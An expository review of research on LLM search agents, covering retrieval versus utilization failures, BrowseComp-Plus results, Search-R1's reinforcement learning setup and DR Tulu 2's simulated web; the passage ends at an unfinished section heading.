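# Search agents and the use they make of the evidence they retrieve

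## What search agents do and what it means to use evidence

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries while it works on a question and decides when to stop and answer. A search engine runs the queries on either the open web or a fixed collection of documents and returns the results as text. Deep research systems, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, are search agents for long tasks and often produce a cited report. Academic groups build smaller agents with public weights, such as Search-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

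A search agent can give a wrong answer because it never found the document it needed, or because the model answered wrongly even with that document in its input. Better queries and search engines help with the first failure but do little for the second. Researchers disagree about which failure matters more, and part of the disagreement is about what should count as using a document.

### From one retrieval to many

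Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. On its own, a language model has only what it learned from training text up to some cut-off date, and it can state falsehoods fluently. In RAG, the system passes the user's question to a search engine and adds the top few results to the model's input before the model writes its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as one that retrieves once and generates once. If the first results are poor, the model cannot search again.

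Searching once with the whole question works when the answer is in one document that resembles the question. It works badly when the searcher must learn a name from one document before looking for the next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the problem on a benchmark of hard search questions with a fixed set of documents. Human annotators marked the documents that support each question, called evidence documents, of which there are about six per question. The researchers gave each whole question to a search engine as a single query. BM25, a classic method that matches words, placed 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever that compares numerical representations of texts, placed 14.5% there. Five results cannot include six documents, but both scores were far below what that limit allows. When OpenAI's GPT-5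 worked as a search agent with the same neural retriever, still seeing five results at a time, it made about 22 searches per question, which together returned 79% of the evidence documents.

### One question, step by step

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The question never mentions bread, but the answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*.

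A run might go as follows, though the queries here are invented. The model reasons that the description could fit a review of some traditional food, and searches for reviews on the history and science of fermented foods. Five results come back, each with the opening lines of the document, but none fits. The model tries bread instead, and one result is an abstract, dated May 2023, about how history, ritual and religious belief shaped the breads of the world. That looks right, but the snippet does not show who the authors were, so the model opens the page and reads their names. A search for one name leads to a staff page at the Haldia Institute of Technology in West Bengal, which lists an assistant professor. A search for another leads to the profile of a researcher with a doctorate from University College Dublin. These details match the clues, so the model answers with the title.

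Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write this loop down formally. It follows ReAct, a common scheme in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. At step t the model receives the running history

hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, each τ is a stretch of reasoning, each a is an action, and each o is whatever the action returned. From this history the model produces its next stretch of reasoning and its next action, which is either a tool call or the final answer. The agents in their study have two tools. "Search" returns five results with snippets of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and "visit" returns the full text of a document. The harness, meaning the program around the model that runs the tools and assembles its input, stops a run after 128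 turns or 150 minutes. The full record of a run is its trajectory.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout a run, and only the history changes. What the agent finds can therefore affect the answer only through the context, which is all the text the model can read at a given step. A page that the search engine returned forty steps ago can no longer affect the answer if its text has dropped out of the context and the model made no notes on it.

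A search can return the right document without putting the answer in the agent's context, because the agent sees only a snippet. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, the answer appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one of the documents that contain it. For the rest, an agent that reads only the snippets of those documents never sees the answer. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. Some of the gain may have come from extra searching, since the model also ran 10.0 searches per question, up from 8.7. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, opened documents only 0.27 times per question on average and gained about one point.

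### Finding and using as two factors

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, split accuracy into two factors:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

"Retrieved" means that the search has fetched at least one passage with enough evidence to answer the question. "Used" means that the model successfully draws on that evidence in its final answer, and the vertical bar restricts the count to questions where retrieval succeeded. If an agent retrieves sufficient evidence for 80 of 100 questions and answers 60 of those 80 correctly, its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. It misses 20 questions because the search didn't find enough evidence and 20 because the model didn't use the evidence successfully. Another agent could reach the same accuracy by retrieving sufficient evidence for only 60 questions and answering all of them correctly, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the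 two agents.

The factors are also not fully independent. More searching may raise P(retrieved), but it also adds text to the context, which may lower P(used | retrieved). The questions that require a long search may well also be the ones whose evidence is hardest to interpret.

The equation simplifies in two respects. It has no place for closed-book answers, the ones a model gives from memory. The full version is

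P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(correct | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(correct | not retrieved)

and the last term can be large or small depending on the model: with no retrieval at all, GPT-5 answered 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and GPT-4.1 about 4%. Memory muddies the other term too. A model may have the right document in its context and give the right answer because it knew the answer already, so accuracy after successful retrieval tends to overstate how much the model used what it found.

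The other simplification is to assume that one passage is enough to answer a question. Most hard questions need several documents, and a model can retrieve only some of them. Researchers classifying real failures then have to decide whether to classify such a case by the documents the model found or by the ones it missed.

Liu and colleagues focus on gold documents, the subset of evidence documents that contain or directly yield the final answer. They classify a wrong or missing answer as a **retrieval gap** if no search returned a gold document, and as a **utilization gap** if at least one search did. Missing answers include runs that ended early, for instance because the context overflowed.

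The rule's great merit is that it is mechanical and needs no judgement about what went on in the model. But it sorts failures by what the search returned, not by why the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues treat a gold document as sufficient to derive the answer, whereas the annotators of BrowseComp-Plus only had to decide whether a document contains it. In the bread example, the page with the abstract would be gold because it contains the title. The staff page in West Bengal does not contain the title, so it would be evidence but not gold. An agent that saw the abstract among dozens of other food papers, but never found the staff page, would have had little reason to pick the right one. The rule would classify this failure as a utilization gap, though more searching would have fixed it.

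Liu and colleagues address part of this problem by separating utilization gaps in which the agent retrieved every gold document from those in which it retrieved only some. This does not catch the bread case, where the missing page was not a gold document. It also does not catch cases where the answer in a gold document lies beyond the snippet, because the document counts as retrieved even if the agent never opened it. The opposite error is also possible. If the annotators missed a document that contains the answer, an agent that read it and still failed is recorded as having a retrieval gap.

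### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Applying any such rule requires knowing which documents were the right ones, and BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers released in 2025, does not identify them. Its 1,266 questions were designed to be hard to answer by browsing and easy to check because each has a short, definite answer. Agents normally search for the answers on the live web, where pages appear and vanish, search providers change their rankings without notice, and benchmark answers can leak onto public sites. If an agent fails there, it is hard to tell afterwards whether it could have reached the page it needed.

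BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed set of documents. The original version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers collected them. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages that support every clue. o3 failed to find these for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 questions because they could not download at least one of the pages, which left 1,005. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the documents for the remaining questions. They marked the passage that justified each clue, decided whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question, and searched for replacements for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In cross-checks, the students agreed over 80% of the time on average. After these checks, 830 questions remained.

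Searching would be trivial if the collection held only helpful pages, so the researchers added distractors, which are texts that look relevant but do not support the answer. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results per query. The final corpus has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 gold documents and 76 distractors per question.

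With the corpus and labels fixed, a researcher can change one part of the system at a time, for example by testing six agents with the same search engine or one agent with several. After each run, a program compares the identifiers of the returned documents with the labels and computes recall, the share of marked documents that the searches returned. A judge, usually another language model, is needed only to decide whether the final answer is correct.

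This setup is less like real searching. The 830 questions are those for which o3 or a student could assemble the evidence, so questions whose evidence was hardest to find dropped out, and the choice of pages may favour those o3 finds easily. A hundred thousand documents is also tiny next to the web. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size in 2025 by adding a large set of general web pages, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. They call the result about ten times larger than the original, but it is nearly a hundred times larger. The retrievers ranked in the same order as before. Qwen3-32B with the neural retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1% accuracy, and the only other agent tested, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1, also started at about 10%. The test suggests that the ranking of retrievers holds in a larger collection, but because both agents were weak to begin with, it is little evidence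 of how strong agents would cope.

The strongest systems now correctly answer about nine in ten questions on the original BrowseComp. The scores below come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and from Steel.dev's leaderboard as of October.

| System | Weights | BrowseComp | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents together | closed | 93.3% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents in parallel | closed | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
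| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | open | 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 87.4% | OpenAI |
| AREX-2, 27 billion parameters | open | 84.0% | Steel.dev |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | open | 83.4% | Steel.dev |

Open models have nearly caught up here, and a small one like AREX-2 is not far behind. But these scores are for whole systems, including their search tools, token budgets and ways of managing context. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers and several limits on the number of searches. Its best result, in August 2026, was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and 25 turns.

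Most of the agents that researchers have analyzed in detail are weaker than this. The six that Liu and colleagues studied scored between 38.0% and 74.1% on BrowseComp-Plus. The most common causes of their failures may differ from those behind the last tenth of questions that a frontier system gets wrong.

### Search better, read better, or control the context

Chen and colleagues (2025) emphasize search. They kept the agent and the documents fixed and replaced BM25 with the neural retriever. GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 14.3% to 36.8%, while both made slightly fewer searches. Since only the retriever had changed, the improvement must have come from what it returned. They also note that GPT-4.1 answers more than nine in ten questions when it is given all the evidence documents directly. On this view, the models already read well enough but lack the documents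 they need.

Liu and colleagues also favour better searching, but they think the problem lies in the queries. Their six agents all used the same retriever, so differences in what the agents found had to come from what they asked. Liu and colleagues want agents to notice when a line of search has failed and try a new angle, and they argue against simply searching more. This is in slight tension with the finding by Chen and colleagues that the agents that searched most did best, but the two studies covered different ranges. Chen and colleagues compared agents that made one or two searches with agents that made more than twenty, while the typical run in the study by Liu and colleagues had between 14 and 33. For their strongest agents, Liu and colleagues recommend prioritising better checking of answers over further work on retrieval.

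Lu and colleagues reject the premise that a model which has the right document will go on to find the answer in it. They want agents to "read better", and offer a toy model of why they fail to. Let the context consist of N segments, exactly one of which holds the evidence, and let the model attend effectively to only T of them. If N is much larger than T, then

P(correct) ≈ (T / N) × P(correct | evidence segment)

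and every further page of irrelevant text lowers the odds. Their remedy is a component that reads the retrieved documents first and predicts where the useful passages begin and end. A simple program then cuts out exactly those passages and passes nothing else to the model that answers. If the component picks the right segment with probability q, accuracy is at least q × P(correct | evidence segment), which beats the original whenever q is greater than T / N.

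The algebra is right, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that attention works like a random draw, so a relevant segment stands out no more than an irrelevant one. The second is that q stays constant as N grows, even though the component that selects segments also has to read the additional text. Experiments are needed to test whether real models behave this way.

The remaining proposal is to control what enters the context, which means changing the harness more than the model. A standard harness appends every result to the history and never removes any. Liu and colleagues, who make this proposal in addition to their advice on queries, found that search snippets filled most of the context in all six of their agents. They suggest removing duplicates, returning fewer results per search, and clearing out old snippets once the agent has taken in their content. DeepResearch-Slice overlaps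 with this proposal because it also shortens the text that the model reads, but it trains a component to pick out evidence for a particular question, while a harness can apply a blunt rule, such as dropping everything before a certain point.

Crude rules for managing an agent's context can affect its score a good deal. According to the notes on Steel.dev's leaderboard, the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% on BrowseComp with a strategy that its developers call "discard-all", and 69.0% with simple context folding. The choice made little difference for Kimi K3, which scored 91.2% when the harness compacted the context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when the model kept everything in a million-token window. Neither comparison shows whether the change helped the models find evidence or use it. A cleaner context could make the answer easier to spot, leave room for more searches or lead to better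 queries, and we couldn't tell from a gain in accuracy alone which of these had happened.

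## How Search-R1 and later search agents are trained

A language model can learn to search by imitating records of successful searches. Producing these records takes a lot of work, because a person or a stronger model has to write out every query and reasoning step. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and the model's parameters are updated to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works for search even when the score depends only on the final answer. The idea came from DeepSeek's R1 models, which had learned long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers.

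### The loop and its tags

Search-R1 writes each run as one stream of text, with four pairs of tags to mark thinking, search queries, retrieved information and the answer. The model writes all of the tags except those for retrieved information, which the surrounding program inserts along with the search results. The model receives a short explanation of the format and an instruction to reason whenever it gets new information. It receives no advice on how to search well or check a result, because Jin and colleagues wanted to see what the training would produce without it.

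A run goes like this:

1. The model generates tokens until it closes a search query or an answer, or simply stops.
2. If it has closed a query, the program sends the query to the search engine, puts the top three passages between information tags and appends them to the text. The model then continues from there.
3. If it has closed an answer, the run ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program appends a sentence saying that the action was not correct and that the model should rethink.

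The instruction permits unlimited searches, but the program allows only four actions. The published pseudocode counts the answer as an action, which would leave three searches. But some example runs contain four searches followed by an answer, so in practice the cap seems to apply only to searches.

One of those examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called Curious was born. A model must identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning without a search engine. It guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 searched for the perfume and found a Wikipedia passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for Spears's birthplace and found a passage that gave it as McComb, Mississippi. That was enough to answer the question, but the model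 ran one more search, on the location of McComb, before giving the right answer.

### From one score to an update

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it doesn't. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model gets no bonus for following the format, which it learned anyway. Jin and colleagues also chose not to use a neural network to judge answers, partly because of the extra computation and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

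Training looks for parameters that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a question, y is a whole run, r is the reward and π is the model in training. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the model it started as, π_ref, and a small weight (β = 0.001) lets it drift a long way if the reward improves.

The expected reward has no direct formula, so the algorithm has to estimate from sample runs which way to change the parameters. Jin and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises

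J = E[ (1 / Σₜ Iₜ) × Σₜ Iₜ × min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ ) ]

The sums are over the tokens in a run. For each token, ρₜ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better the run turned out than expected. The update makes the token more likely in that context if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round (ε = 0.2), which keeps a few lucky runs from changing the model too much.

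Iₜ is the mask, the part that search makes necessary. It equals 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. The mask for the perfume run is as follows.

| Part of the run | Origin | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that the singer must be identified; query about the fragrance | model | 1 |
| Passage that names Britney Spears | search engine | 0 |
| Reasoning about Spears; query about her birthplace | model | 1 |
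| Passage that gives McComb, Mississippi | search engine | 0 |
| Reasoning about McComb; query about its location | model | 1 |
| Passage about the city | search engine | 0 |
| Final reasoning and the answer | model | 1 |

Without the mask, training would also push the model towards reproducing the Wikipedia article on the perfume word for word after a correct answer, and away from it after a wrong one. Neither is useful, because the model didn't choose those words. Retrieved text can also make up much of a run, since each search can add as many as 500 tokens.

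The mask only removes the training signal for predicting the retrieved passage, so the model can still learn to read it. The model's later tokens depend on the passage, and the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) passes through that dependence. If paying more attention to the sentence about McComb makes the correct answer more likely, the update can strengthen that attention.

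Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 across seven test sets when trained with the mask and 0.343 when trained without it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it.

### PPO and GRPO

To compute the advantage, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to forecast the final reward from any point in a run. With Jin and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the small KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's forecast at that point. When the answer is right, most of the credit therefore goes to tokens written while success was still in doubt. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 before the first query about the perfume and 0.9 once the birthplace has appeared. If the answer is right, the reward is 1, so the tokens of the first query have an advantage of 0.7 and those written after the birthplace appeared have an advantage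 of 0.1.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. It runs the same question several times, five in the main experiments, and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If two of the five runs succeed, the average is 0.4, so before any rescaling every token in a successful run gets an advantage of +0.6 and every token in a failed one gets −0.4. The useful query about Spears and the unnecessary one about McComb get the same credit. When all five runs succeed or all five fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about searching from that question.

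GRPO learned faster, since a critic needs time before its forecasts are any good, but its reward collapsed after many steps where PPO's stayed stable. Jin and colleagues prefer PPO for that reason. The final scores are less clear-cut. On the 7B base model PPO averaged 0.431 and GRPO 0.350, but on the other three models they tried, GRPO was ahead by about 0.01. (A base model has had only general pretraining, while an instruct model has also learned to follow instructions.)

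Unstable training may explain most of the large gap on the 7B base model. When Jin and colleagues cut the group to a single run, which reduces GRPO to the much older REINFORCE method, the average score rose from 0.350 to 0.410. Larger groups sped up learning but made training more likely to collapse. When it did, the researchers evaluated the last working checkpoint.

### What Search-R1 achieved in 2025

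The models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5, and an appendix adds the 14-billion-parameter version. The search engine was E5, a neural retriever, over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training took 500 steps on eight GPUs and used questions from Natural Questions (NQ), where one article usually has the answer, and HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to need two. The tests covered both datasets and five others. The averages below are the share of answers that matched the reference exactly. For the two methods that involve reinforcement learning, they show the better of the base and instruct models.

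| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer without search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| RAG | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 0.325 | 0.431 | 0.479 |

The 7B model's gain over RAG was largest, in relative terms, on questions that need several steps. Its score rose from 0.058 to 0.196 on MuSiQue, a hard multi-step dataset, and from 0.585 to 0.638 on TriviaQA. We would expect this if the model had learned to search in steps. The 3B base model apparently had not learned to do so, since it scored 0.049 on MuSiQue and 0.088 on Bamboogle, another multi-step dataset, about the same as RAG with a model of its size.

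Some of Search-R1's improvement over RAG comes from training rather than searching. The RAG model had no training on these datasets, and training helped even without a search engine, raising the 7B average from 0.181 to 0.276. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form. The untrained 3B model scored 0.134 when it answered directly and only 0.015 when it reasoned first, which looks more like a formatting problem than a loss of knowledge. A fairer baseline would have been a model that received the same reinforcement learning but got one fixed set of passages per question. Jin and colleagues didn't include one, so we can't tell from their results how much Search-R1 gained from better queries and how much from better reading.

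Jin and colleagues also varied the number of passages returned per search, which bears more directly on reading. The 7B base model averaged 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. A single passage often misses the relevant text, while five include more irrelevant text. Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text does damage during training as well as at test time, because a model that keeps receiving unhelpful passages may learn to rely less on retrieved passages. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, training can cause a utilization gap that cleaner search results at test time wouldn't entirely close.

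### What the reward leaves open

An exact-match reward is the same whether the answer came from a retrieved passage or the model's memory. The 7B base model trained without a search engine correctly answered 29.7% of the test questions in NQ and 24.2% in HotpotQA, the two datasets that Search-R1 trained on. When a model can answer a question from memory, it can get the full reward without using anything it retrieved.

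In one published run that Jin and colleagues class as a success, the model may have relied on memory for part of its answer. It was asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. It searched three times and found Henry's date of birth. Two of the searches returned the same passage about Hoyer. Jin and colleagues print only part of that passage, and that part contains no birth date. The model still gave Hoyer's birth date as 7 December 1973 and answered correctly. The date could have been in the part they cut, or it could have come from memory. The reward is 1 in both cases, as it would be for a correct guess.

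When a run ends in a wrong answer, its good steps receive no reward. Another question asks for the director of a film whose cast included Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television western *Bonanza*. The first search correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal. The second did not find the film, and the model repeated the query word for word. It then searched for a film by Sam Peckinpah, though none of the printed passages had mentioned him, and gave Peckinpah as the answer. The correct answer was Louis King. In training, both the useful first search and the final guess would have received a reward of 0.

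A model can also read the evidence correctly and get no reward. For one question about Weezer's debut album, the reference answer is "The Blue Album". The model retrieved a passage saying that the self-titled album is often called "The Blue Album", repeated this correctly in its reasoning, and answered "Weezer". That is the album's actual title, but it doesn't exactly match the reference answer. Jin and colleagues list the run among the failures and mention irrelevant passages as a possible cause, although this passage was relevant and the model interpreted it correctly.

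An outcome reward can still encourage good queries because training averages over many runs. A query that finds Ray Teal leads to the right director more often than one that doesn't, so over time the reward should favour it. Search-R1 did learn to search more as training went on, though it wasn't directly rewarded for searching. But an outcome reward can only teach behaviour that changes the score. Checking an answer that is already right never changes the score, and neither does basing the answer on a passage when the model could have answered correctly from memory. Later researchers have added rewards for using evidence, which the section on training models to use evidence covers.

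### Why Search-R1 stops early on hard questions

Chen and colleagues tested a later, 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 on BrowseComp-Plus. With the neural retriever, it answered 10.36% of the questions correctly. It averaged 1.69 searches per question, which returned 10.17% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches with the same retriever. Chen and colleagues gave Search-R1 the prompt it was trained with, so unfamiliar instructions can't explain why it stopped searching so early.

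Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, matched that accuracy with 0.94 searches per question and a recall of 7.80%. Despite its training for search, Search-R1 searched only slightly more and was no more accurate. The comparison reflects poorly on Search-R1, though it is loose because Search-R1 was probably built on an older Qwen model.

Search-R1 probably searches so little because of its training. NQ questions tend to need one search and HotpotQA questions two, and the program stopped every run after four actions, so a tenth search could never help during training. Small models can search more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, made 1.9 searches per question at the lowest setting and 23.9 at the highest, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The higher setting also gives the model more time to think, so the extra searches can't explain the whole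 gain, but recall also rose, from 17.4% to 49.3%.

Xiao (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, argues more broadly that a model trained under a fixed budget can't adapt when the limit changes in use. The proposed method therefore varies the budget during training, which has two phases. In the first, the prompt states how much of the budget remains and guides the model in using it. The second removes this help and samples different budgets. The reward combines accuracy with low budget use, which counts for more on questions the model usually gets right. The method outperformed its rivals at every budget tested, including some outside the training range, but the tests were on general and multi-step question answering, which rarely requires hours of searching.

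### Training for long searches: Tongyi DeepResearch

Training an agent to search dozens of times requires questions that need that many searches, and people write such questions slowly. Later developers therefore generate them automatically. *FALCA* (2026), which proposes a training method for small search agents, describes several examples. DeepMiner-32B is trained on hard questions constructed in reverse, and WebSailor-32B on questions designed to leave the searcher very uncertain. WebSailor's developers first ran a model on these questions, kept the successful trajectories and trained the model to imitate them, a step called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning.

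Agent training starts earlier still for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba. According to *FALCA*, the agent's developers combined agentic mid-training, post-training and automatic data synthesis. Mid-training comes between general pretraining and the final tuning. The model keeps learning to predict text, but from material chosen to build a particular skill, here acting as an agent. Mid-training addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. If a model never finishes a forty-step search, there is no successful run to reward.

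During reinforcement learning, Tongyi DeepResearch searched the live web through a commercial service. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes this as the usual arrangement and says it limits long searches because every query costs money and takes time, providers cap the number of requests, and some requests fail. Beyond a certain point, adding processors no longer speeds up training, because they are all waiting for search results.

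Agents that also handle images have to wait for even more steps to finish in each run. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained such agents with up to 128,000 tokens of context and 75 rounds of tool use, lists image processing and web page loading among these extra steps.

### DR Tulu 2 and its simulated web

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes the first version of the agent, which followed the common pattern. It started from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and was trained first on example trajectories, then by reinforcement learning with three tools: a web search that returns snippets, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search over scientific papers. The agent was meant to write long answers, which can't be scored by exact match, so its reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that changed during training. In its December 2026 announcement, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, Ai2, the nonprofit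 institute behind both versions, puts the first agent's search fees at about $5,000 per training run.

For the new version, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with local collections of documents. A framework called DR-Anything builds these in three steps:

1. The developers supply a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as company names or user queries. A deep research agent explores the documents from each seed and gathers facts that the agent in training won't be given.
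2. From these facts it writes a question and a verifier, which is a set of criteria for grading answers. With a company as the seed, for instance, it might find a change in debt across several annual filings and ask what caused it.
3. The framework simulates the queries that an agent would be likely to try on that question, fetches the resulting web pages once, and adds them to the local collection.

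The last step is there because an agent rarely goes straight to the right document. It follows wrong leads, and on the live web these take it to real pages. If the collection held only the relevant documents, a bad query would return either nothing or, worse, the answer.

The researchers built three such environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained DR-Tulu2-4B in them one after another. The method is broadly similar to Search-R1's, though the scale is very different. Both use reinforcement learning to train an existing model with a local search engine, without examples from a stronger model to imitate.

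| | Search-R1 | DR-Tulu2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Documents | Wikipedia from 2018 | web pages, company filings and scientific literature |
| Maximum length of a run | 4,096 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Maximum number of actions | 4 | 150 tool calls |
| Reward | exact match | a verifier for each question |

A single attempt often involves more than 100 searches, and a whole training run can generate about 10 million. In the comparison Ai2 reports, search fees were $17.52 with the simulated web and $4,548 with the live web. The average wait for results per attempt was 0.8 seconds with the simulated web and 186 seconds with the live web.

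These savings would be worth little if the agent did badly on the real web, as some earlier researchers had found after training with local search. Chen, Faria and colleagues tested whether simulation had the same problem by training one agent in simulation and another on the live web, then evaluating both on the live web. Average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation.

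Across ten benchmarks, DR-Tulu2-4B averaged 49.3%. The best earlier open agent in the comparison, Tongyi DeepResearch with a separate model to summarise pages, averaged 39.6% despite being more than seven times as large. On BrowseComp, DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6%, which is strong for a 4-billion-parameter model but only about half of what the leading systems reach. These scores grade final answers, so they don't show whether training improved the agent's searching or its reading. The reward doesn't separate the two either, because it still grades the answer. One grade now covers a run of up to 150 tool calls, so a good query in a failed run is even harder to credit than it was in Search-R1.

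Chen, Faria and colleagues ran two further experiments that do bear on searching. In one, they kept the training questions fixed and changed only the documents. The agent did better after training with the added web pages than after training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. In the other, they changed the retriever. An agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and was more accurate on the live web than one trained with a strong neural retriever.

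The result for retrievers surprised them. The 2025 BrowseComp-Plus paper, which has the same first author, Zijian Chen, had suggested that an agent might be harder to train with BM25 than with a modern retriever, because BM25 finds fewer relevant documents. A plausible reason for the opposite result is that the first query usually fails with a weak retriever, so the runs that earn a reward are mostly those in which the agent rephrased and tried again. With a strong retriever, an agent can stop after one or two searches, as Search-R1 did, and still earn the reward. If so, how long an agent keeps searching depends partly on how much it had to search during training, and a retrieval gap at test time may come from training with too strong a retriever.

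## Experiments that hand the model all the evidence

An oracle experiment tests a model's reading separately from its search. Researchers put the right documents directly in the model's input and ask the question. In the equation that Lu and colleagues use, this sets P(retrieved) to 1, leaving only P(used | retrieved). If a model answers well when given the documents but badly when it has to search for them, its errors in ordinary use seem to arise before the final reading.

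An oracle can also remove only part of the search. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) restricts the search first to the right company filing and then to the right pages, so the gain at each step measures how much the skipped stage was lowering performance. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built on published meta-analyses, places the right articles ahead of the ordinary search results in one condition and supplies only the right articles in another. The conditions differ in how much irrelevant text the model has to read, which affects its results considerably.

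### Every labelled document in the prompt

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on BrowseComp-Plus with two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. The prompt for each question contained all the evidence documents for that question. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly in this condition and in three others.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents at all | 3.86% | 0.96% |
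| Own searches with BM25 | 14.58% | 3.49% |
| Own searches with the best neural retriever | 35.42% | 10.36% |
| All evidence documents supplied | 93.49% | 83.25% |

Both models do so badly without documents that very little of their accuracy in the last row can come from memory. GPT-4.1 still got 54 questions wrong. Human annotators reviewed all 54 and confirmed that the documents answered them, so these were failures of reading or reasoning. Qwen3-32B got 139 wrong, but in 50 of those cases the documents were too long for its context window. When they fit, it answered about 89% correctly.

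The two models are 10 points apart when given the documents and 25 points apart when they search with the neural retriever. Chen and colleagues conclude that open models read almost as well as proprietary ones and fall behind mainly in combining reasoning with search. Qwen3-32B's behavior in its own runs fits that conclusion, since it searched less than once per question on average.

Their comparison of retrievers also points to search, and it is in one way the cleaner experiment because the model always receives the documents in the same form. The table gives recall and accuracy for five of the models.

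| Model | Recall, BM25 | Accuracy, BM25 | Recall, neural | Accuracy, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8% | 19.0% | 35.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 50.8% | 36.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 35.5% | 28.7% | 52.6% | 42.9% |
| o3 | 56.6% | 49.3% | 73.2% | 63.5% |

Every model became more accurate when its searches returned more of the evidence, but the same amount of evidence did not make every model equally accurate. Claude Opus 4 found half of the evidence documents but was hardly more accurate than GPT-4.1, which found little more than a third. Chen and colleagues measured closed-book scores below 4% for both, so memory doesn't explain this. Opus 4 may often have found several documents for a question but missed the decisive one, or it may have found what it needed and not used it, and average recall can't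 distinguish these possibilities.

### What else changes when the search disappears

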